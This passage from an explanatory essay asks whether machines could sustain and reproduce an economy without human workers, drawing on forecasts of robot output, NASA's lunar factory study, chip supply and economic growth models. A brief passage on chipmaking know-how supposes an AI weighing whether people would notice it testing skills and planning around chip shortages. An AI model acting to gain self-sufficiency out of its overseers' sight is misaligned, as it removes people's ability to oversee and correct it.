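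Forecasts that don't assume a sudden jump in ability are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expects humanoid shipments to exceed 510,000 in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year in China alone, according to Global Times (2026), excluding robots that companies make for their own use. Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s. The forecasts for 2030 are about equal to the number of humanoids that gear makers could already supply, so gears would hold production back only if demand rose much faster than forecast.

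### A billion robots that wear out

Even 10 million robots a year would not be many for a whole economy. Billions of people do physical work. A fleet of *N* robots that each last *L* years needs *N*/*L* new ones a year just to stay the same size. For a billion robots:

| Average life | New robots needed each year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 billion |
| 5 years | 200 million |
| 10 years | 100 million |
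| 20 years | 50 million |

If robots last five years, the 200 million replacements needed each year are 12,500 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. They would need 1.2 billion planetary reducers a year, 400 times what the world makes now. With the same lifespan, 10 million new robots a year could maintain a fleet of at most 50 million. That might be enough to keep AI systems themselves running, which Cotra thinks would take "millions of bodies", but it would not be enough to feed, house and look after eight billion people unless cheaper specialised machines did most of the work.

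No humanoid has worked for five years, so it is unknown whether one would last that long. At 20 hours a day, five years is 36,500 hours, or as much as a person works in 18 years. Figure's robots at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours, and their forearms often failed. Hands may wear out much faster than bodies. Tianji Intelligence's five-fingered hand is rated for a million grasps. If each hand reached that limit in 69 days, a billion two-handed robots would use up more than 10 billion hands a year. Simple grippers should last longer.

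Repair could extend these lifetimes, but it is a separate skill from manufacturing. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on a design for a self-copying factory, list repair and replication as different behaviours of a machine system. A robot factory may repeat the same steps every day, while a mechanic must first find out what has gone wrong. Repair could also occupy many robots. If each robot needed an hour of work from another robot for every 20 hours it ran, a fleet of a billion would include about 50 million full-time mechanics.

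Assembly would take far less. If 120,000 people working 2,000 hours a year built 10 million humanoids annually, they would spend 24 hours on each robot. RoboFab's planned staff would spend about 170 hours on each if the factory reached 60% of its target output. A robot working at human speed would do either amount of work within nine days. Neither figure includes the labour needed to make gears, motors, metals and chips, which an industry without people would find harder to supply for itself.

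### Closure and the lunar factory

Closure is the share of parts, materials, energy and know-how that an industrial system can supply for itself. Engineers worked out the idea in detail at a 1980 NASA summer study, where they designed a factory that could build copies of itself on the Moon. The study's chapter *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory would have to make all its own parts, generate enough power in the right form, and control everything without outside instructions.

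The factory would start from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would strip-mine the soil around it, melt some into paving slabs and haul the rest in for processing. One part of the factory would extract chemical elements, another would turn them into components, and a third would assemble them. The designers assumed that the seed could produce 100 tons of machinery like its own each year.

They started with a simple test. Take the factory apart and ask whether it can make every piece. If it can't make some bearing, add a machine that can, but the new machine has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines. If each original part brings in on average *r* new ones, a factory that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with

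1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + ...) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*)

provided that *r* is less than 1. At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2,000 parts, and at 0.9 it is 10,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve closure. The NASA team argued that it does end, because all existing machines consist of a finite number of shafts, motors, wires and other parts.

The factory must make every kind of part it needs, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. Industry can make every kind of part in the billion robots, but at present it can't make them fast enough.

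### Why the last few percent is hardest

The study's calculation for raw materials shows how quickly the cost of closure rises near the end. If an element makes up a fraction *O* of the finished machine and a fraction *I* of the soil, and the factory recovers a fraction *E* of what the soil contains, then each kilogram of machine requires

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

kilograms of soil.

If a lunar factory builds a machine of 99% iron and 1% copper, the copper determines how much soil it must dig. Lunar soil is about 13.2% iron and only 14.4 parts per million copper, and the study assumes that the factory recovers 93% of each. The iron for a kilogram of machine requires 0.99 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 8 kg of soil. The copper requires 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 750 kg, more than 90 times as much.

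More realistic mixtures of materials behave the same way. The NASA team based one mixture of 84 elements on what American industry consumes, another of 28 elements on a list of what people use, and a third of 18 elements on its own factory design. All three passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product, but full closure took 2,984 kg, 1,631 kg and 45 kg respectively. The factory could therefore dig much less soil by using fewer and more common materials.

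Other studies at the time estimated that factories in space could reach 90 to 96% closure. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts" because a factory needs small amounts of them from outside. They included electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make, so it made sense for a factory on the Moon to get them from Earth.

Percentages by weight can mislead for that reason. A robot without its chips may have 99.9% of its mass and still not work. A missing 1% can stop all output, as with Cotra's thresholds for farming.

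Industry on Earth has already achieved closure of parts. The NASA team pointed out that an industrial economy with people in it makes all the machines that make its machines, but did not know how small such an economy could be. The share that machines cannot yet supply is mostly human work, such as fixing a conveyor, adjusting a furnace or deciding that a batch of steel is bad. Like vitamin parts, this work has to come from outside the automated system, but an industry without people would have no outside source for it.

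### Chips

Chips were among the original vitamin parts, and they have become much harder to make since 1980. Robots could use a substitute for copper if engineers found one, but they can't work without computers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, estimated that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. If the supply of new chips stopped, AI systems would gradually lose the hardware they ran on.

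Suppliers turn quartz into silicon wafers, and chip plants then print circuits on the wafers in thousands of steps. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has its own chain of specialised suppliers.

An engineer who develops AI for a chip plant in the United States has estimated how advances in AI would affect chip production. The estimate assumes an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, plus capable humanoid robots. Over the next two or three years, output of the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead of 14%, which is 20 to 30% faster. After three years at the highest rate, output would be 65% above today's, compared with 48% without these advances.

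The engineer argues that waiting limits the industry more than thinking does. Assembling a lithography machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. A wafer can take months to process, and engineers have to run many of them to find out why some chips fail. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no simulation predicts, so advanced plants have typically needed one or two years of trial and error.

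Robots add little in this estimate because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced plant except repair and maintenance. The engineer also worries about robots' mistakes, since one that confused two similar seals and fitted the wrong one could cause enormous losses.

The engineer describes the 20 to 30% figure as a guess. The waiting times are a strong reason to doubt a sudden jump within three years, but a weaker guide to the next ten or twenty, when AI might help to invent a faster way of printing circuits or a better simulation. The engineer accepts that either would change the outlook.

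The estimate also measures how much extra output AI could add while people still worked in the plants, not what a society without workers could produce. If those people left, their small share of the work would matter far more, because it consists of repairs, without which the plants would soon stop.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In a thought experiment by Lee, all the employees of the semiconductor industry vanish, but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and many of them have never had a reason to write this down.

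AI Impacts makes a similar point about robots. Much of the chip industry's knowledge passes between engineers through apprenticeship, and rival organisations have found it hard to copy. Even robots with perfect hands would lack this knowledge, just as most people can't run a chip plant despite having good hands. An AI that relied on skills it had never tried would be taking a risk, but trying them first would take time and people could easily notice.

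If chips last five to seven years and restarting the industry takes decades, as these two estimates suggest, machines would run out of computers before they learned to make new ones. They might gain time by running fewer chips, keeping spares or turning off less important systems. A reader of the AI Impacts article complained that it overlooked obvious partial fixes of this kind because it did not approach the problem as an AI would. AI companies also have a strong reason to collect chipmaking know-how beforehand, which would help the machines.

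How strong the reason is depends on what limits chip production. Lee doubted that automating the last jobs in a plant would pay very well, since machines already do the routine work and the remaining staff mostly fix things. Cotra replied that AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is preparing to make, so anything that made it easier to open plants would be valuable. Clara Collier, the moderator, added that a shortage of trained staff comes up whenever Americans discuss making chips at home. Lee granted that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the difficulty was passing on Taiwanese expertise rather than doing the physical work. If he is right, the most valuable thing to automate would be expertise that is hard to record.

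### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra and Lee both estimated when machines might become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and reproduce themselves with no people left. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a conversation with Cotra that the magazine Asterisk published in 2026, Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

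Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots' bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee largely agreed, because costs fall quite predictably as production grows once it has started. Going from 50,000 robots a year to 200 million is a 4,000-fold increase, or about 12 doublings. That would take 12 years at one doubling a year and seven years at the 2026 pace. Seven years fits Cotra's forecast, and 12 is not far outside it. Denain and Rivière extrapolated similarly and got about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031, but called the figure speculative because it starts from such a small base.

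So Lee and Cotra differ little on the arithmetic. Lee doesn't think the 12 doublings have begun, because he doesn't consider today's humanoids early versions of the robot needed. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and the hundred million or billion cheap, easily repaired robots that could replace people. Cotra thinks regulation, habits and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years once the abilities existed.

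Lee's main evidence is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. After visiting a university that used them, he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that making them more reliable and easier to repair took work, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch earns little. These robots are about as simple as a mobile robot can be, so a humanoid with dozens of joints should have more trouble. But the low profits weaken the comparison, because a robot that could keep a chip plant running would earn much more than one that delivers lunches.

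Collier asked what would happen further up the supply chain, where there are many parts and profits may be small. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together instead of one at a time. π0.7 succeeded at some unfamiliar tasks, which gives this view a little support, but those tasks were household chores.

Lee also suggested that steel and plastic may never match a living hand, which heals when something cuts it. Engineers can build aircraft that beat birds in many ways, but they can't build a bird. Cotra responded that very capable AI might skip humanoids and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades, and the existing evidence about robots has little bearing on it.

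In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applied her three thresholds to the whole chain that produces AI, from power stations to lithography machines. She expects AI research to pass them first, over roughly the next five years. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including mining and electrical engineering, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, automating production would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Denain and Rivière's limits on gears and factories would then start to matter, as would repairs, according to Lee.

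Lee and Cotra agree on what to watch. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with poor hands, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have roughly tripled in a year, but he also wanted to see the robots' cost and repairability, and robots that greet visitors provide little evidence of either. Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robots stopped getting better. Helix 2.5 and GEN-1 suggest that they are still improving.

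### How many people are still needed

Cotra guesses, and Lee agrees, that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, counting those who mine, make chips, generate electricity and do every other job in the supply chain. Neither based this on an actual count. Cotra would like somebody to map the chain, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people needed falls.

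The robot industry would employ few of the people needed. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 workers, around 1% of the total even if that total is only 10 million people. The rest would work elsewhere in the chain, often at the scattered sites that Lee worries about.

For a long time, automation may not reduce the number of people an industry needs. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire people to do the rest and then expand. If machines do 99% of the work and output grows a hundredfold, the industry still needs as many people as before.

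Japan's attempts at factories without people fit this pattern. Freitas and Zachary describe a government study from the mid-1970s that envisaged a plant where a crew of ten would replace about 750 workers. The study also listed "self-reproduction" among its aims. FANUC planned to run its robot-making plant near Lake Yamanaka with 100 supervisory staff in 1980, its first year, and 200 five years later, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. More than 40 years on, FANUC's factories still have engineers on call. Engineers automated nine in ten jobs early on and have spent decades trying to automate the rest. However, these machines mostly follow scripts and could never repair themselves, and general-purpose robots might take over the remaining jobs much faster.

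Some people would also keep working under a proposal for slowing AI down from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The economy would still roughly double every year, and 8% of Americans, more than 25 million people, would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The percentage doesn't show how many of them the economy would need and how many would have work because customers or laws favored human workers.

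### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They deliberately leave out robots that help to make more robots, because the effect would start only once many capable robots were already at work. They expect it to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Tesla and Figure both plan to use robots on their own production lines, according to Counterpoint Research.

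Robot labour would help most where people are scarce or slow to train, such as on building sites and in new gear factories. It would help less where the delay comes from curing concrete or testing wafers. Economists have used growth models to study whether each generation of robots could build a larger one quickly enough to matter.

The estimates also count mostly humanoids, although in 2025 manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners). A society without workers would probably use many kinds of machine and save humanoids for the awkward jobs. It might then need far fewer than a billion humanoids, but each extra type of machine would add parts that factories would have to make and robots would have to be able to replace.

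## Economic theory of production and planning without human labour

Robots that build robots would remove the limit that the supply of workers puts on production. A country can add machines as fast as its factories can make them, but it can't manufacture people to run them. Economists have modelled what might happen to output if machines ran themselves, and the results depend heavily on whether machines do all the work or only nearly all of it. The economists assume that robots can do the work, so their models can't show that this is possible.

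### The last human task

Economists often describe output as the result of many tasks that complement one another:

*Y* = (Σ *a*·*x*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

For each task, *x* is the amount that people or machines get done and *a* is the task's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. *ρ* sets how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When *ρ* is below zero, every task is essential. For example, unlimited pumps are no use to a town with nobody to install them.

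Suppose *ρ* is −1, which turns the formula into

*Y* = 1 / Σ(*a*/*x*)

and start with every *x* at 1, so that output is also 1. Now let machines take over 99% of the tasks by weight while people go on doing the other 1% as before. If the machines do ten times as much, output rises to 1 / (0.99/10 + 0.01), or about 9. If they do 100 times as much, it reaches 50, and at 1,000 times it reaches 91. Even unlimited machine work takes it only to 1/0.01 = 100.

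The ceiling on output disappears if machines also do the last 1% of the work. Ten times as many robots then produce ten times as much output. The equation sets no limit on this growth, although supplies of gears, factories and raw materials would.

The same equation applies if everyone stops work on the same day. If people still do an essential task, its *x* falls to zero when they leave, and so does output. An economy could be a hundred times richer than today's and still not have reached adequacy, the point at which machines alone can produce any output.

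Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce tasks weak links. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who are economists at Stanford, derive a general version of the ceiling. If machines can do without limit the tasks that now make up a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*) is the elasticity of substitution, another way of writing how easily tasks replace one another. At *ρ* = −1, *σ* is one half, and automating 99% gives the hundredfold rise. Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, which gives only a sevenfold rise. With that value, unlimited machine labour for all the thinking work in the economy, about a third of output, would make the United States just 18% richer.

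In this formula, everyone stays in their old job. People who lost their work to machines could instead help with the last 1%. If all of them could do it, 100 times as many people would work on it and the ceiling would be 100 times higher.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if people do the same work as before | Rise if everyone moves to the last 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks can't replace one another at all) | none | 100-fold |
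| 0.3 | 7-fold | 720-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 1 million-fold | 100 million-fold |

Small changes in *σ* change the ceiling greatly, as the huge numbers at the bottom show. Nobody knows *σ* for an economy like this, so there is reason to distrust any single figure for the ceiling.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not matter much because freed workers could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks. The 20-fold figure is cautious in one respect, since it holds even if tasks can't replace one another at all. But it requires freed workers who can do the remaining tasks. A former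 accountant, for example, would need several years of training to be much help in finding out why a chip plant's wafers keep failing.

### How soon the weak links might go

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation came from moving work from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

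Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points. The broad finding that automation matters for growth seems safe, but the numbers they use in their forecasts are less certain.

In one forecast, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the equations must stop applying before then.

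If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower forecast, growth over the next 75 years is indistinguishable from growth under full automation, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures whether the last task would be automated.

Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, and professional sport. Robots that moved, perceived and reasoned as well as people could do the rewiring. Customers may want a person for the other two, but a machine economy could maintain its power stations without those services.

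Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, argues that automation will come much sooner than Jones expects. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their different views of how much weak links limit growth.

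The camps agree more about a society without workers than their forecasts suggest. Even in Jones and Tonetti's equations, growth explodes once machines can do every task, and the dispute is over when that will happen. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI even as they delay the benefits, because someone who breaks a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. An economy run entirely by machines would have many such links.

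### An economy that would not miss people

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Growth can't continue without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, moving goods and doing science, but it can continue without more supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality and, he suspects, academic economics.

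He proves that, as computing power grows, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, possibly with some human help. If they did only part of it, that part would keep expanding while the human part stood still, and the human part would hold everything else back. Leaving supplementary work aside, output then becomes

*Y* = *A*·(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people do, and *A* converts both into output. Before this point, people and machines multiply each other's work. Afterwards they merely add to it. If *Q* is 99 times *H* and everyone stops work, output falls by 1%. With Cotra's thresholds, such an economy has passed adequacy and parity but never reaches supremacy, because even a slow worker saves a little computing power and removing that worker can't raise output.

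Restrepo's figures suggest that this is a long way off. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. Even at the low end, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^24, about 8,000 times the 10^21 he gives for all the world's computers. His figure for computers rests on a 2023 estimate, and computing power has grown quickly since.

He assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work needs, and he counts energy as part of *Q*. The model leaves out gears and robot hands, so it is a good guide to what people's work would be worth once machines could replace it, but not to how soon factories could build those machines.

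### What a robot earns

Whether companies would want robots in such numbers depends on what each one earns. Binder supposes that a humanoid costs $30,000, roughly what it might cost if factories made humanoids in the same volumes as cars, and that it replaces a person who costs $30 an hour. Working round the clock, it does $720 of work a day and repays its price in six weeks. A robot that is 2.5 times slower than a person, like the ones that load bearings at ZhaoFeng, does $288 of work a day and repays its price in about 15 weeks.

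Both figures leave out repairs, electricity and human help. With those included, the number of days needed is

*P* / (*h* × *w*/*k* − *c*)

where *P* is the price, *h* the hours worked per day, *w* the hourly wage replaced, *k* how many times slower than a person the robot is, and *c* the daily running cost. If the slower robot works 20 hours a day and costs $100 a day to run, it earns a net $140 a day and repays its price in about seven months. One that is ten times slower than a person, at the bottom of the range that Rivière and Denain found typical in early 2026, earns $60 a day and never repays it.

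Repairs could easily be the largest cost. The five-fingered hand that could reach its rated million grasps in 69 days would fail before the 15 weeks were up. But even a robot that took two years to pay for itself would be a good investment for most firms, so if robots could do the work reliably, cost would probably not hold back their use.

The payback period would also change as robots spread. A wage of $30 an hour reflects how scarce workers are, and a billion robots would make the same work much cheaper.

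### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They wrote the paper for the research group Forethought and call it a rough note. They expect the expansion to go through three stages.

At the start, AI directs human workers and plans the work of whole factories, much as in the weaker version of self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee discussed. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the output of the average worker, triple that of the average firm, and double the number of manual workers as people who lose office jobs take up physical work. Together, these gains multiply to about tenfold. That is probably too high, because the most productive firms are productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, and the calculation counts some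 of this twice.

Next, robots replace the human workers, and a network of automatic factories makes its own robots, parts and machines. Eventually nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of atoms) replaces the factories. Small things, such as bacteria, copy themselves faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the automation of physical work to lag behind progress in AI. Thinking work is easier to automate because there are more records of it to learn from and it takes place entirely on computers. Its automation also scales up faster, because a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make its first few million. They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every year or less, and robots every one to four years.

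The last doubling in the number of the world's factory robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if robots did all the work, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. They base this on American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. Round-the-clock work and better management by AI might cut the time to a year.

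Davidson and Hadshar also did their own payback calculation. A $100,000 humanoid that does the work of six labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, repays its price in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover the whole cost of a new factory. This and the expense of building quickly lengthen the payback time to one to two years, though cheaper AI labour might shorten it again. Their final estimate is "about one year" in one place and "a few years" in another.

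Davidson and Hadshar then argue that growth would accelerate, because the cost of most products falls as factories make more of them. When they extend this trend until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, they get a doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall. This range is too wide to be much use for predicting the end point, so they rely on comparisons with living things instead. Rats can double their numbers in six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

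Binder has better evidence for the early speed. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, list what each industry buys from every other. Binder took the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He replaced workers with robots and chips and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. Its physical output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years when he allowed for construction times. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changed the result, because they are a small part of the total.

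The economy would need several years to reach that pace, because it would start with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière think likely by 2030. Meanwhile, investors would bid up the price of machinery and building work, so goods would cost more at first, and factories might even hire more people.

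Binder's doubling time assumes that robots can do every job in physical production from the start and leaves out services like babysitting, while Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration comes from forecasting how long it will take to automate the jobs. Binder's calculation is therefore more relevant to a society that already has such robots. Its main weakness is that the tables show what a chip plant buys and owns, but not the unwritten know-how of its staff, without which the same equipment could produce far less.

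### Breakaway

Expansion also costs money, and some of today's investment comes from workers' savings. If automation cut wages, it might therefore cut off part of its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when this would stop mattering. They divide income among human workers, the owners of ordinary capital such as buildings, and the owners of artificial labour, meaning AI that does a worker's job but that people can own and multiply like any other machine. Breakaway occurs when

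*B* = (savings from capital income) + (savings from artificial labour's income) − (investment needed to continue automating)

is above zero.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 35 goes to capital, 15 to artificial labour and 50 to wages, and that owners save 40% of their income, or 20. If continued automation requires an investment of 24, *B* is −4 and workers' savings have to cover the shortfall. After further automation, artificial labour earns 35 and wages fall to 30. Owners now save 28, so if the required investment is still 24, *B* is +4 and owners' savings alone can fund continued automation.

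Breakaway can happen even if automation shrinks the economy. If total income had dropped to 90 in the second case, with the same division, owners would save about 25, which is still more than 24. This is because income has moved from workers to owners. So an economy could keep automating past the point where doing so raises total output.

Edhan and Hellman separate breakaway, which concerns money, from the question of who does the work. In the example, people still earn 30% of all income, and production might stop without them. An economy could therefore pass breakaway long before its machines were self-sufficient.

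Edhan and Hellman also explain why many jobs may still need people after most tasks are automated. If a job consists of *n* essential tasks and machines can do a share *β* of all tasks, chosen at random, they can take over the whole job with probability *β*^*n*. With 95% of tasks automated and ten tasks to a job, that probability is about 60%, so about 40% of jobs still need a person. As *β* approaches 1, total pay can fall toward zero while the few remaining workers each earn as much as before, or more.

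### Mises, Hayek and Lange

These models do not specify who decides what to make. Jones and Tonetti, like Restrepo, assume that competitive markets put every machine to its best use, while Binder assumes a planner who divides output between consumption and new factories. A society without workers or managers would need either a market in which machines trade or a machine that plans for everyone.

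*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises the socialist calculation debate, in which economists argued over whether planning could work. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without private owners of mines and factories, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no real prices. A planner could count the tonnes of bronze and steel needed to make each pump, but could not tell which pump used up less of what society valued.

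In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. The board would raise the price of bronze when there was a shortage and lower it when there was a surplus, until supply matched demand.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planning board would never have the knowledge it needed. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to make a trip half empty or which warehouse has spare stock, and people can't put some of it into words. Prices reflect this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and thousands of pump makers use less copper without hearing about the flood.

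Lange later thought that computers had settled his dispute with Hayek. He said that if he rewrote his 1930s essay, he would answer Hayek, "so what's the trouble?" In his view, a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", and the market was an old-fashioned way of solving them. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* dates this reply to 1967 and connects it with Chile, where Salvador Allende's government was developing computerised planning when a coup overthrew it in 1973.

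### Solving a plan and filling in its numbers

Lange was right about the arithmetic. Suppose that making a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, that making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel, and that people want 90 units of steel and 50 of electricity for themselves. Total output then has to satisfy

steel = 0.1 × electricity + 90
electricity = 0.5 × steel + 50

and the answer is 100 of each. A computer can solve the same kind of problem for thousands of products. Leontief used such equations in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

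Hayek's objection concerns the numbers that go into the equations. Someone has to find out that steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and notice when a new furnace changes that. The American tables take years to compile, which is why Binder was still using the 2017 tables in 2026. Someone also has to find out that people want 90 units of steel rather than 80. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay in the newsletter Knowledge Problem, calls the difficulty "superficially computational but actually cognitive".

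Automation would make the production side of planning easier. In Hayek's argument, the person on the spot knows about the half-empty lorry or the worn seal. Without workers, a robot is on the spot, and it can send its sensor data to any computer that needs it. Tacit know-how would also be less of an obstacle, because a skill that a machine has learned is a file that people or other machines can copy. Planning would still have to cope with rare events that no robot had met before. And if rival companies owned the robots, they might have good reasons to withhold or falsify their data.

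### Headquarters and the local manager

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig put Hayek's argument into a model of a firm, in which a headquarters and two local managers each decide how much effort to invest. The parameter *λ* measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates everything, and *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of that effort's value the manager could realise alone. If headquarters has all the knowledge it needs, central ownership is certain to be better whenever

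*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

For example, if managers could realise a fifth of the value on their own, coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. In Hayek's case, where managers can't pass on their local knowledge, the result reverses and it is better for them to own their shops.

According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI weakens the case for decentralized control by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can use and by increasing the number of shops that headquarters can track. If headquarters can track only 100 of its 1,000 shops, coordination has to be about ten times as valuable to justify central control as it would if headquarters could track them all.

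Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find examples of centralised decision-making from long before modern AI. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide what each shop stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons why control might remain local, including rare situations with little data, laws that require human decisions, and distance. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make decisions on board.

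Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local operators. In a restaurant chain, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply is at headquarters, while the local work is already written down in a manual. An AI with the headquarters' skills could let a local owner leave the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

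Goldfarb's doubt seems justified. Even Walmart's planners work inside a market, where they can see what rivals charge and what suppliers will accept. The examples show that one firm can plan a great deal with the help of outside prices, but they don't show that a whole economy could plan without them. The model also favours local ownership partly because it motivates human managers to work hard. Machines might not need that incentive, which would strengthen the case for central control in a society without workers.

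The economist Daron Acemoglu questions whether AI would preserve the decentralised market that Hayek favoured over central planning. *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work*, a 2023 column reprinted in Khaleej Times, points out that a few large companies lead AI development and that their business is centralising information. A market dominated by such companies may not make much use of scattered knowledge either.

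### Finding out what people want

Even machines with good information about their own factories cannot directly observe what people want. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think machines may never learn people's wants perfectly, though online shops already predict many purchases. Predictions from past sales reflect what people chose from the goods on offer at the time, so they are a poorer guide to what people would give up for something new.

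A planner could keep the shops, give everyone an income to spend as they liked, and have machines make more of whatever sold out and less of whatever stayed on the shelf. This is close to what Lange proposed in the 1930s, with a computer in place of the planning board. It would probably work for shoes and furniture, and trials of AI agents running real shops already test a very small version of it.

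Consumer purchases don't show how much of the economy's output people would rather invest in new factories than consume now, or whether a city should build a park or a port. They also give more weight to the wants of people with more money. If one person has a thousand times as much to spend as another, the machines will build the first person's yacht before they repair the second person's roof, and the plan will be correct by the standard of consumer spending. What a machine economy makes would therefore depend on who receives its income.

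### Who would own the robots and buy the output

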